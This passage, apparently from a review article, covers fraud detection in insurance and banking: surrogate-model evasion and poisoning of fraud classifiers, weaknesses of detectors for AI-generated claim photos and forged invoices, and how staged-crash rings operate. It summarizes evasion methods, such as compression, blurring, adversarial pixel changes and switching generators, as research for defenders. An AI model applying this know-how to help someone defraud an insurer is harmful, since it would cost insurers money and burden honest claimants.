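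The models were also weak to begin with. The LSTM had an F1 score of 0.419, a measure that combines the share of flagged records that were fraudulent with the share of frauds caught. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it caught 18 frauds and misclassified 50 of the 200 test records. Random changes to the records alone cut XGBoost's accuracy to 7%. Pang and Li didn't test whether retraining would help, and they recommend work on defences as the next step.

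### A stand-in for the bank's hidden model

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) ran a much more informative test in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulating two months of thefts from bank accounts. They trained six detectors on transfers from an Italian bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. The legitimate transfers were real and most of the frauds were artificial. The detectors did well on ordinary frauds, catching 90% to 94% of them, with false-positive rates of 4% to 9%.

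The attacker in this simulation couldn't freely test frauds on the bank's detector, so he trained a substitute model on older transfers from the same bank and submitted only the frauds that the substitute didn't flag. Carminati and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a determined attacker with limited resources could build such a substitute, and that frauds designed to evade it often evade the real detector too, even if the two use different algorithms.

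The stand-in rejected about nine in ten of the frauds the attacker considered. Of those he submitted, the bank's detectors let through 49% to 83%, compared with 6% to 10% of ordinary frauds. The detector eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the 30 victims, and the bank protected their accounts. By then the attacker had stolen between €42,000 and €388,000 in total, depending on the detector and his strategy.

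The detector never caught the attacker when he had an exact copy of it, and he stole up to €1.03 million. He got no consistent benefit from knowing only which features the detector used and when the bank retrained it. In this test, hiding the exact model protected the bank much more than hiding the list of features.

The attacker also benefited from his earlier successes, because the bank recorded each undetected fraud as a legitimate transfer and later retrained the detector on it. Researchers call this form of attack poisoning. The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) consider poisoning impractical against payment systems, because even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect the training.

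The two views may be compatible. When the attacker had limited knowledge, his transfers made up at most 0.024% of the bank's data, which seems too little to change the whole model much. But the detectors also compare each transfer with the customer's past behaviour, and an undetected fraud becomes part of that history. This probably explains much of the growth. Something similar could happen in insurance if a garage's staged claims go undetected and give it a record of apparently honest work.

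### How far retraining restored performance

The bank's detectors were already retraining every one or two weeks during these attacks. The choice of schedule made no substantial difference overall, but against an attacker with full knowledge, weekly retraining almost doubled the neural network's losses. Frequent retraining can't correct a detector that takes its labels from its own decisions, because the frauds it missed are labeled honest in its training data.

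Paladini and colleagues then tried a different kind of retraining. They altered real transfers to resemble what a careful thief might submit, found the ones the detector would have passed, and added them to the training data labeled as fraud. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and took large sums early.

| Detector | Stolen before | Stolen after | Victims protected before | Victims protected after |
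|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | €65,000 | €4,000 | 91% | 98% |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | €63,000 | €55,000 | 84% | 90% |
| XGBoost | €265,000 | €0 | 71% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | €239,000 | €36,000 | 70% | 92% |
| Neural network | €273,000 | €151,000 | 60% | 76% |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | €350,000 | €31,000 | 57% | 96% |

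This retraining gave complete protection with XGBoost but helped the combined system very little. Against a more cautious attacker, the combined system lost 32% more money after retraining.

The defence also increased the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A false-positive rate of 5% would rise to between 5.7% and 9.1%. The test period contained about 170,000 transfers, so each extra percentage point means about 1,700 more honest transfers are flagged.

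The retrained detectors still caught almost nothing from an attacker with full knowledge, but he stole 18% to 84% less. He submitted only frauds he knew would pass, and after the retraining these were fewer and worth less. A bank that looked only at its detection rate would have seen almost no benefit. The same could be true of an insurer whose detector forces fraudsters to file smaller claims.

These results depend on the bank knowing roughly what kind of attack to expect. Paladini and colleagues also tried two general defences, one that looks for unusual training data and one borrowed from image recognition, but neither helped consistently. Lunghi and colleagues describe training on simulated attacks as a very incomplete defence, since it usually gives no guarantee against other kinds of attack. It can also make the model less accurate when nobody is attacking.

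Recovery was much more complete in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, where the defender could obtain correct labels. They simulated attackers who probe a classifier and then evade it. The tests used data on phishing websites, mouse movements by humans and bots, and handwritten digits, as well as an artificial dataset. Each data stream had 20,000 cases, half of them malicious, and the main attack began halfway through.

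Without retraining, accuracy averaged 69% to 74% over the whole stream. If accuracy held up until the attack, it must have fallen to around 50% afterwards, the score of a model that passes every malicious case. A model that received the correct label for every case immediately, and retrained when its errors increased, averaged 94% to 98%. It did about as well in a longer test with five rounds of attack, while accuracy without retraining fell to between 51% and 55%.

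No insurer can label every claim, so Sethi and Kantardzic also tested a method that needs fewer labels. They divided the features between two models, used one to make the decisions and kept the other hidden. An attacker can learn what satisfies the first model but gets no feedback from the second, so a rise in disagreement between the models is a sign of an attack. The defender labels a batch of cases and retrains only when that happens.

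This kept accuracy at 91% to 97% over the five rounds, with labels for about 5% of cases. A standard drift alarm, which monitors the model's low-confidence cases, went off in at most two of the five attacks because the attackers avoided such cases. An insurer could copy the method by leaving some red flags out of the fraud score and using them only to detect changes, but the score would probably be less accurate and somewhat easier to evade.

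When fraud is rare, random audits are an inefficient way to collect frauds for retraining. In a further test on the artificial data, 5% of cases were malicious and the defender could label only 5% of the batch. Retraining on randomly chosen cases gave an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.84 when the defender prioritized cases on which the two models disagreed.

Attackers can also target the drift alarm. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) considers attackers who change their data so gradually that neither the classifier nor the alarm reacts, and the system comes to accept the new data as normal. The paper concerns attacks on computer networks, but a garage that raised its estimates a little each month might have the same effect on an insurer's system, particularly if the insurer compares each estimate only with recent ones.

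### Features that fraudsters can't easily change

How much damage an attacker can do also depends on which features he controls. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) simulated a card thief who learns only from whether each fraud succeeds. He chooses features such as the transaction amount, but may be unable to change the history of the card or of the shop's payment terminal. They tested him on artificial card data against a random forest and a neural network, which had caught 82% and 81% of ordinary frauds.

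Against the random forest, 75% of the thief's 4,000 frauds succeeded when he controlled every feature. When he controlled neither history, only 28% succeeded, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds that the random forest missed. Against the neural network, his success rate was 89% with full control and 97% without control of either history. Evidently, features that a fraudster can't change don't protect a model by themselves. The model probably also has to give them enough weight that he can't compensate by choosing the other features well.

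The two models looked equally good on ordinary frauds, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. Random forests also did comparatively well in Paladini and colleagues' simulation before the special retraining. But tree-based models aren't always safer, since Pang and Li found that random changes did more damage to XGBoost than to their neural network.

Well before these experiments, insurers had tried to use features that are hard for fraudsters to change. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba offered return-freight insurance, which pays the shipping costs when a buyer returns a purchase. Organised groups got discounts from courier companies but claimed the full shipping price. Liang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2019) that features such as the number of claims in the past month stop being useful as soon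 as a group changes its tactics. They expected the links between people who work together to be more stable.

They therefore built a network of about three million accounts and devices, linking each account to the devices it had logged in from. Their best model combined each account's own features with those of its neighbours in the network and had an F1 score of 0.623, compared with 0.547 for a model that used only the account's own features. Another method that used the network scored 0.535, so the links helped only with a suitable model. The labels came from Alibaba's older rules, so the scores measure agreement with those rules, and some accounts that the rules had cleared were probably fraudulent.

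The results from actual use are more persuasive. Each month an insurance professional checked 300 accounts chosen at random from those the system had flagged. More than 80% of the flags were correct, and the system covered 44% more suspicious accounts than the old rules. The estimated savings were modest, at just over $10,000 a month. Because the professional checked only flagged accounts, Alibaba couldn't tell from these checks how many fraudsters the system missed.

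Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the links changed more slowly than the claim counts. The idea is plausible, since a group can easily spread its claims over more months but has to buy more devices to stop sharing them. It may buy those devices if the profit per account is high enough.

### Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones

A direct way to test a model's stability is to train it on earlier cases and score it on later ones. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports such a test for a model that combines financial transaction details with features of the surrounding network. The model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random illicit transaction above a random legitimate one, fell from 0.977 in the validation period to 0.853 in the later test period. Its average precision fell from 0.925 to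 0.537.

Illicit transactions also became rarer, which lowers average precision even if the model ranks transactions as well as before. Rarity doesn't lower ROC-AUC in the same way, so the fall in ROC-AUC suggests that the model probably got worse at ranking. Adding network features was not enough to keep performance stable. The test can't show whether offenders were avoiding detection or the transactions had changed for other reasons.

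Many published results don't come from tests of this kind. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a large share of detection results in computer security are invalid because the training data includes cases from after the test cases. A model tested this way was already trained on the newest methods, so it looks better than it would in use. *ChequeMark* (2026), which presents a system for detecting fraudulent cheque deposits, acknowledges this weakness in its own evaluation, which used artificial data and split clients into training and test groups at random, without regard to time.

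*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a design that insurers could copy. It trains a fraud model on the earliest 60% of transactions and tests it on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. It checks separately whether the transactions have changed and whether the same features still indicate fraud. An insurer could use the second check to look for red flags that no longer indicate fraud, but would still have to work out why.

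Comparable tests on insurance claims seem to be rare, and changes in how many claims insurers investigate would complicate them. Goldar and colleagues warn that this number varies with staffing, regulation and the investigators' priorities. If an insurer investigated unusually many claims in one year, a model may learn to treat features typical of that year as signs of fraud. It would then do badly on later claims even if fraudsters had changed nothing. Goldar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

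### From simulated fraudsters to real claimants

Simulated fraudsters face much lower risks than real ones. In the *FRAUD-RLA* test where the thief controlled every feature, only 15% of his first 300 frauds got past the random forest. He failed about 255 times and carried on. An insurance ring with 255 refused claims would probably attract an investigation, and investigators could then look for other claims by the same people. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, too, catching a fraud protects only one customer and doesn't affect the attacker's other thefts.

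Lunghi and colleagues reply in *FRAUD-RLA* that human investigators see only the few most suspicious transactions, so a fraudster only has to get past the automatic checks. This is partly true of insurance too, but employees who handle repairs can notice a fraud without a score, as they did at Fremtind. A claimant also needs evidence of a loss, and producing it can add to the risk of detection.

Real fraudsters also can't change their records as freely as some of the simulations allow. Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many features of a payment depend on earlier transactions, and that its features have to be consistent with each other. The same is true of a claim. In Pang and Li's data, the severity of the incident was the most important feature, but a claimant who described a serious crash as trivial would find it hard to justify a large payout. Tests that count successful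 evasions ignore how much smaller the payout might be. Paladini and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the money stolen.

The data in these tests is another weakness. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few real frauds and that their attacker benefited from training his stand-in model on data from the same bank. An outsider with data from elsewhere might do worse. Sethi and Kantardzic defend simulated attacks on the grounds that adversarial drift depends on the classifier in use, so an old dataset can't show how fraudsters would have responded to a different model.

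The simulations may also underestimate attackers. Lunghi and colleagues used the same settings for every attack in *FRAUD-RLA*, and say the results are a lower bound on what a fraudster could achieve by adapting his method to each target. Real fraudsters may not make that effort. According to earlier research they cite, most card thieves don't seem to consider the cardholder's past behaviour before their first fraud with a stolen card.

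## Tests and surveys on forged documents and AI-generated claim photographs

A claimant who invents a loss needs evidence of it, and until recently, faking convincing evidence took some skill. Image generators, AI models that create or alter pictures from written instructions, have made this much easier. In tests, both people and software often fail to recognise these pictures. But most of the measured failures came from unfamiliar generators and ordinary file handling. Only a few tests involve someone trying to beat a detector, and none follows real claimants.

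### From altered invoices to generated photographs

A forger once had to change the figures on a paper invoice by hand, or scan it and match the typeface. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, describes a progression from physical tampering to AI-assisted editing and then to fully AI-generated documents.

According to PetaPixel's *Fraudsters Are Editing Photos of Damaged Vehicles to Claim Insurance* (2024), the insurers Allianz and Zurich saw a 300% rise between 2021-22 and 2022-23 in cases where people used apps to add damage to pictures of cars. The article calls these pictures "shallowfakes" because making them took only a phone app or a program such as Photoshop. The increase covers only cases the insurers noticed, so some of it may reflect closer checking.

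In one of those cases, fraudsters copied a picture of a tradesman's van from social media, added cracks to the bumper and submitted a fake repair invoice for about £1,000. Allianz UK (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, but now attributes the crack to AI photo editing. Reports of AI fraud could therefore rise partly because insurers have started applying the term to older kinds of editing. Allianz caught the fraud by finding the original picture online, identical except for the crack.

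Another claim, for £80,000, came with a photograph of a kitchen floor under water. Allianz found that the kitchen had never flooded. It first discovered that the repair invoices were fake and that the property had already needed major renovation. Closer analysis of the photograph then showed inconsistent ripples, and reflections that didn't match the kitchen cabinets. In a third case, a fraudster staged an accident with one Mercedes and used AI to give it the number plate of a similar car that was for sale online. Investigators noticed that the two cars were different models.

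Some false evidence still involves no AI. In *The White Lie Effect*, the British insurer Admiral lists photographs of damaged luggage that a claimant had found on the internet, alongside a watch that an AI filter had made to look damaged. Admiral says many of the manipulated images it sees are amateurish, but it can only describe the ones it caught, and better fakes are less likely to be caught.

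Insurers have published less about forged medical records. Aviva mentions exaggerated medical claims on travel policies, some with documents that failed detailed scrutiny, but doesn't say whether AI produced the documents.

### How detectors work

Insurers can look for five kinds of evidence that an image is false.

Pasting a new figure into a photograph of an invoice often leaves edges that are too sharp and fine detail that doesn't match the paper around it. Older tampering detectors search for these local mismatches. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Natural Images* that AI editing can remove them, because the model redraws the area to blend in with its surroundings.

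An image file's metadata usually records when and on what device someone took the picture, and sometimes which program last saved it. If the date is a month before the reported collision, the insurer has reason to question the photograph. But Milliman's *Accidents that never happened* (2025), a consultancy's study of AI fraud in motor insurance, warns that fraudsters can easily get round metadata checks. Missing metadata is also weak evidence of fraud, because many messaging apps strip it from every picture.

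Many image generators work on a small internal version of an image and then enlarge it, which leaves faint regularities in the fine detail. People can't see these traces, but a detector can learn to recognize them from examples. JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of recent generators, attributes detectors' poorer performance on compressed images to the loss of these traces.

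**Reuse of known images.** Software can reduce each picture to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of pictures from earlier claims and online. This works best if insurers pool their images. In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, the head of counter-fraud at the Insurance Council of Australia says organised criminals in Australia send the same damage photographs to several insurers, hoping that the companies don't talk to each other.

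An investigator or a program can check a claim for consistency, such as whether the car in a photograph is the insured model or whether the items on an invoice add up to its total. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which language models write code for plausibility checks of this kind.

| Evidence | Ordinary compression | A new generator | Deliberate editing |
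|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of editing | Blurs the mismatches | May leave none, because it redraws the area smoothly | Photographing a printout of the fake hides many of them |
| Metadata | Often disappears when an app saves the file again | Makes little difference | Anyone can delete or rewrite it |
| Generator marks | Weakens them | May leave marks the detector has never learned | Blurring, resizing or calculated noise can hide them |
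| Reuse | Has little effect | Can produce a new image with no original to find | Cropping, mirroring or redrawing can prevent a match |
| Consistency | Has little effect | Makes fewer visible mistakes, but conflicts with other records remain | The claimant has to make every document and fact agree |

Reuse and consistency are the most durable signals, and detection in the Allianz cases relied mostly on them. Checking them takes longer and requires records that an image detector doesn't have.

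### Tests on photographs

The closest published test to an insurer's problem is *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), a study from Montreal. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including car damage, household damage and receipts. They had a language model describe each photograph, then gave the descriptions to six image generators to make 1,200 counterparts. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures.

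The participants were right 64.8% of the time. They detected 93% of the pictures from the easiest generator, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51% of those from Flux-2-Max. Tan and colleagues call the last two results indistinguishable from chance. This is slightly too harsh, because the participants called only about 36% of the real photographs fake, and someone guessing at random at that rate would have detected only about 36% of the generated ones.

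People also wrongly rejected 38% of the real photographs of car damage and 51% of the real receipts. Those who rejected a real receipt often pointed to creases, warping or uneven alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. Telling claims staff to look more carefully for flaws could make this problem worse.

In Milliman's study, participants were 50% accurate on AI-manipulated photographs of car damage, and experienced staff did no better than chance. A Milliman partner gave a slightly lower average of 46% in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. The study's quiz had 20 pictures of damage such as flat tyres, hail dents and broken mirrors, and neither age nor experience with fraud made a significant difference to accuracy.

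Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models that can read images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made the opposite kind of mistake, never calling a real photograph fake but catching on average only 44% of the fakes, and only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Three specialised detectors did worse, and one missed all 1,200 fakes. Combining the models helped little because they tended to miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, whereas four independent detectors with the same average accuracy would have missed about 10% in common.

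Newer models have done somewhat better on a different set of images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly as apparent evidence about news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It ranked the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, came first with 79.2%. At least three-quarters of the detectors missed at least 37% of the fakes.

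The table below shows what some of these results would mean for an insurer. The last column assumes that 2% of claim photographs are fake and that investigators pursue every flag. The two studies used different images, so comparing their rows doesn't show which evaluator is better.

| Test | Evaluator | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Hit rate if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | People without training | 65% | 36% | 4% |
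| Tan and colleagues | Four general-purpose models (average) | 44% | 0% | 100% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Yu and colleagues | B-Free, a specialised image detector | 36% | 3.1% | 19% |
| Yu and colleagues | FakeVLM, a model trained to find fakes | 67% | 50% | 3% |

The 100% figure is unreliable because, even with no errors on 200 real photographs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would cut the hit rate to about 38%. The figure for untrained people is probably too pessimistic, because participants knew some of the pictures were fake. A claims handler who expects nearly every photograph to be real would accuse fewer honest customers but miss more fakes.

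Small edits to real photographs were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had 20 pairs of original and edited images, and most of the 24 detectors accepted both versions in 17 of them. In one pair, the original showed two vehicles parked at a shopfront, where they created a fire hazard. Someone edited out the vehicles and submitted the picture as evidence that the hazard was gone. None of the detectors told the two versions apart. An insurance customer who lengthens a crack or deepens a dent in a photograph makes the same kind of edit.

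The best scores on this benchmark may also overstate how well models would do on claim photographs. General-purpose models did well partly because they could use captions, watermarks and their knowledge of public events. On the 126 images where Yu and colleagues could crop out the surrounding post, GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% before cropping and 34% afterwards. A photograph of a stranger's kitchen doesn't show a public event that a model could know about. An insurer could supply other context, such as the photographs in an earlier claim, but neither benchmark tested that.

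### Tests on receipts and other documents

Fu and colleagues first checked whether fake documents are harder to detect than other fake pictures. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, and put both through the same generators. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. B-Free detected 65% of the fake scenes but 51% of the fake documents. DDA, another strong detector, detected 73% of the scenes and 59% of the documents.

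The reason seems to be that most of a page is blank. Blank paper has little fine detail where a generator could leave traces, while the edges of printed letters have a lot. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a receipt may contain almost no text. Text also changes the scores. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 on areas without text and 0.21 on text-filled areas. An insurer that uses one threshold for every document will therefore get very different error rates on a dense invoice and a short receipt.

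Fu and colleagues' main benchmark, AIGDoc, has about 27,000 fakes from 13 generation methods. Some are new documents, and others are real ones in which a model changed an amount, a date or another important detail. The genuine documents include receipts, invoices, newspapers and examination papers. Fu and colleagues list medical records as at risk, but don't name them among the types they tested.

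Half of the images in each part of the test were real, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing detector, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. A detector trained for the study reached 69.5% using the centre of each image, 79.1% using the area with the most text, and 85.3% when its training also included documents.

That average hides large differences between generators:

| Fakes | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
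|---|---|---|
| Edits by Seedream 4.5 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Edits by FLUX.1-Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
| New documents from GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Edits by Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Edits by Nano-Banana-2 to documents created on a computer | 36.1% | 50.0% |

The last row is the most worrying for insurers, because many invoices now arrive as electronic files that nobody printed or photographed. On these, PROBE did worse than guessing and the specially trained detector did no better. An insurer could avoid the problem for large invoices by asking the garage or hospital for its copy.

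### New generators, file handling and deliberate evasion

Detectors can fail for very different reasons in these tests, and each calls for a different response from the insurer.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on images from 33 generators, with no attempt to evade detection. The detector B-Free, whose training involved material related to Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 98.9% on images from Stable Diffusion 2 but 72.1% on those from GPT-Image-2. Its score probably depends on how closely a generator's marks resemble the ones it has learned. The generator's age doesn't fully explain the difference, because B-Free scored even lower on the older GPT-Image-1.5 (60.2%) and much higher on Nano Banana Pro (92.9%).

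A new image generator is a form of natural drift, because its developer wanted better pictures and a claimant may use it only because it came with his phone. It can still look like adversarial drift in an insurer's data, since only the fraudulent images change. If the generator would have spread just as quickly even if insurers had used no image detectors, claimants did not adopt it to avoid detection.

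Insurers can prepare for fakes from a new generator more easily than for most kinds of fraud, because they can make labelled examples themselves on the day it comes out instead of waiting for investigators to prove a case. Tan and colleagues review earlier research which found that training on each new generator also helped detect fakes from later ones, although a major change in how generators work still reduced accuracy.

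Sometimes a detector needs only a new threshold. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), adjusting the scores of the Effort detector raised its average accuracy from 79.4% to 89.5% with labelled examples, and to 85.1% without them. This works when a detector still scores fakes higher than real pictures but the scores of both have shifted. On the circulating images that Yu and colleagues collected, all ten specialised visual detectors also became worse at ranking fakes above real photographs, which a new threshold can't fix.

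Ordinary file handling weakens detectors even on images from familiar generators. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing an image and resaving it as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 percentage points. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), strong JPEG compression cut the share of fakes an older detector caught to 0.8%. Some newer detectors hold up better. *DailyBench* reports that one called FPD still scored between 74% and 85% on three recent generators after equally strong compression.

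File formats can also make detectors look better than they are. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of text-heavy images, the fakes from GPT-Image-2 were PNG files, while some of the real images were JPEGs. The best detector did very well on the original files but lost the most when the researchers applied JPEG compression, so it may have partly learned to recognise the format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a related problem in a standard benchmark, where stronger compression seemed to improve one detector. About half of that improvement disappeared once the researchers saved every image the same way. An insurer should therefore test a product on images that have passed through its own claims portal, which may compress everything it receives.

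**Deliberate evasion** can be as simple as the resizing and blurring in *Déjà VAE*. An insurer can't tell from the file whether a claimant did this to hide something or merely sent the picture through a messaging app. Someone with access to a detector can also calculate tiny pixel changes that make it accept a fake. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested such changes on three detectors. Light compression helped the detectors slightly, but they generally still accepted the altered fakes after compression or blurring.

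A fraudster may not need any of this. Tan and colleagues point out that the choice of generator matters more than the type of evidence, so he could submit small claims with pictures from several generators and keep using the one that works. That would be adversarial drift, even though each picture alone would look like ordinary output from a new generator.

So far, none of the cases from Allianz or Admiral describes a claimant who altered an image specifically to defeat detection software. This is only weak evidence that such evasion is rare, because claimants who succeeded would not have been caught.

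### What insurers think they can detect

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) reports two surveys from December 2025 and January 2026, one of 300 US claims professionals at manager level or above and one of 1,000 US consumers. Verisk's anti-fraud unit published the study in March 2026. The company sells anti-fraud tools to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in both the size of the problem and the demand for software.

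Of the claims professionals, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, and 32% were very confident about deepfakes. Yet 66% believed that this kind of fraud goes undetected often or very often. A manager could hold both views without contradiction if, for example, she trusts her tools but knows that her company checks few images. The survey did not test anyone's ability to identify images, so it measures only beliefs.

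The tests give reasons to doubt those beliefs. Professionals scored no better than chance in Milliman's study, and most detectors missed the small edits in Yu and colleagues' pairs. The higher confidence about edits may come from experience with crude Photoshop work, which leaves traces that AI editing doesn't. People's confidence was still some guide to their accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where they were right 82% of the time when completely certain and about 30% of the time when close to guessing. Among the AI models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at a confidence of 5 out of 7, and 29% of the time at 7. An insurer therefore shouldn't use a model's stated confidence to decide which images a person will check.

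In Verisk's survey, 38% of respondents said a main difficulty with their software is that it misses too many fraudulent submissions, and 35% said that it produces too many false positives. More than half (58%) use general consumer detection tools, although Milliman warns that many online tools require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data.

An edited photograph isn't always fraudulent. In the consumer survey, 52% thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, while 15% accepted exaggerating the damage and 13% accepted creating a picture of damage that never happened. A detector that correctly reports editing could therefore flag many people whose loss is real. Among insurers, 53% thought that at least half of the policyholders who alter photographs or documents don't realise it may count as fraud.

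### Controlling how claimants record the damage

Since it is so hard to judge an image afterwards, insurers can instead control how claimants make it. The mildest approach is to ask for more evidence. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests asking for original files and for several photographs from different angles and distances, with an object in the frame to show scale. A forger then has to produce several consistent pictures, which is harder than producing one, though better generators will probably make it easier.

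An insurer's own app can refuse uploads from the phone's gallery and require the claimant to take the picture live. A live video call is stronger because the adjuster decides where the camera points. Niels van der Laan, the Milliman partner interviewed by the Dutch insurers' association, also recommends using data from the car to reconstruct how the damage happened.

A digital signature can show whether an image file has changed since capture. The camera or app calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches the signature. C2PA Content Credentials, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of where an image came from and how people have edited it. Image generators can also hide a watermark in each picture they make. Tan and colleagues note that many generators don't add one, and that a fraudster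 can remove it by having another model repaint the image slightly.

A valid signature shows that a particular device recorded the image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. Someone could point a trusted camera at a high-quality screen, photograph another person's damaged car, or break the bumper deliberately. In the Mercedes case, live capture would have made it hard to edit the number plate, but the fraudster could have screwed on a false one. A missing signature also means little while most ordinary photographs don't have one.

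Physical inspection deals with most of these tricks, but checking every claim costs more than it saves, as Dionne and colleagues' figures for audits showed. Motor insurers already get some inspection at no extra cost when they send customers to an approved garage. Van der Laan considers travel and home insurance more exposed, because insurers sometimes ask only for a photograph or a receipt. He also sees a risk that someone could use AI to make a damaged car look intact, buy full cover and later claim for the old damage. To prevent that, controlled capture would have to cover new policies as well.

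These controls take up honest claimants' time and sometimes lead insurers to refuse their claims. Allianz advises drivers to take photographs at the scene of an accident, and most people will use their phone's ordinary camera before they think of opening an insurer's app. A family may have to clear up a flooded kitchen before anyone can inspect it, and nobody can take a live picture of stolen luggage. Some customers don't own a suitable phone. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting in ways that significantly slow legitimate claims or wrongly deny them.

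*Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that an investigations director at a British firm that assesses claims for insurers is worried about genuine footage being dismissed as AI-generated. In Verisk's survey, 36% of consumers said a top concern was that an insurer might deny a legitimate claim after mistakenly flagging its photographs or documents. Of the insurers surveyed, 45% expected to demand stricter documentation or proof of loss within three to five years, and 35% expected claims to take longer.

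An insurer can limit these problems by keeping live capture as the fast option and offering others. It could offer a video call or a visit to customers who can't use live capture, without presuming that they are lying. It could also inspect a small random sample of claims that passed the image checks, to estimate how many fakes got through.

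## Case reports and local statistics on staged accidents

A staged collision causes real damage, so the fraudster doesn't need an AI-generated photograph of a dented car. His accomplices, however, have to tell the same story as he does to the police, a clinic and an insurer. Investigators have used the records they leave to reconstruct several rings in detail, including how some members tried to avoid detection. Police and insurers have also published local figures on crashes and injuries before and after a crackdown, but these are harder to interpret.

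### How a ring stages a crash

*2 Brooklyn men sentenced for staging car crashes on NYC highways* (Kost, 2026) describes three crashes that two men staged on New York City highways in 2024. The men recruited passengers by promising them thousands of dollars. The first man drove, and braked hard so that the car behind would hit his. When one driver stopped in time, the first man reversed into that car. He then got out on the passenger side, and the passengers pretended to be hurt. The second man directed the crashes from another car and afterwards told the passengers which clinics to visit.

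Allianz UK (2026) calls this a contrived accident, because the other driver is innocent, and uses "staged accident" only when both drivers collide on purpose. Most people use "staged accident" for both.

Larger rings divide up the work further. In New Orleans, where federal prosecutors have charged 63 people over staged collisions, drivers called slammers caused the crashes. Spotters drove the getaway cars, recruiters found passengers, and lawyers paid the slammers and then sued on the passengers' behalf, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys* (2026). Some passengers had unnecessary neck or back surgery because higher medical costs led to larger settlements.

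Rings make much of their money from injury claims, and every extra passenger can file one. Strained necks and backs suit them because scans rarely confirm or rule them out. Clinics benefit too. In Massachusetts, an injured person could sue for pain and suffering only if the medical bills exceeded $2,000, so a ring had good reason to run up the bills.

Transport Topics' *Fleets on Alert for 'Staged Accidents' as Spotlight Falls on Louisiana Trial* reports that lawyers for one haulage company found more than 30 suspiciously similar crashes around New Orleans. In these crashes, a lorry had supposedly sideswiped a car carrying several people, neither vehicle had much damage, and the lorry driver either hadn't noticed an impact or denied it. An unknown motorist would then flag the lorry down. Recruiters often find passengers through friends and family, so an insurer may also see the same addresses,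 clinics or lawyers in claims that appear unrelated.

Each of these red flags can have an innocent explanation. Many of the claimants in the New Orleans crashes had hired the same lawyer, Vanessa Motta. Another lawyer for some of the claimants said that Motta advertised on billboards for this kind of case. That was a reasonable argument at the time, but in March 2026 a jury convicted Motta of taking part in the fraud.

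A ring can remove some red flags only by giving up money. Danny Keating, another New Orleans lawyer, agreed to pay his slammer $1,000 per passenger for crashes with lorries and $500 for other crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment for Conspiracy to Commit Mail and Wire Fraud* (2020). Carrying one passenger instead of four in a lorry crash would look less suspicious, but it would cut the slammer's pay from $4,000 to $1,000. The number of passengers should therefore remain a useful red flag for longer than the time of day.

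### The crackdown in Lawrence, Massachusetts

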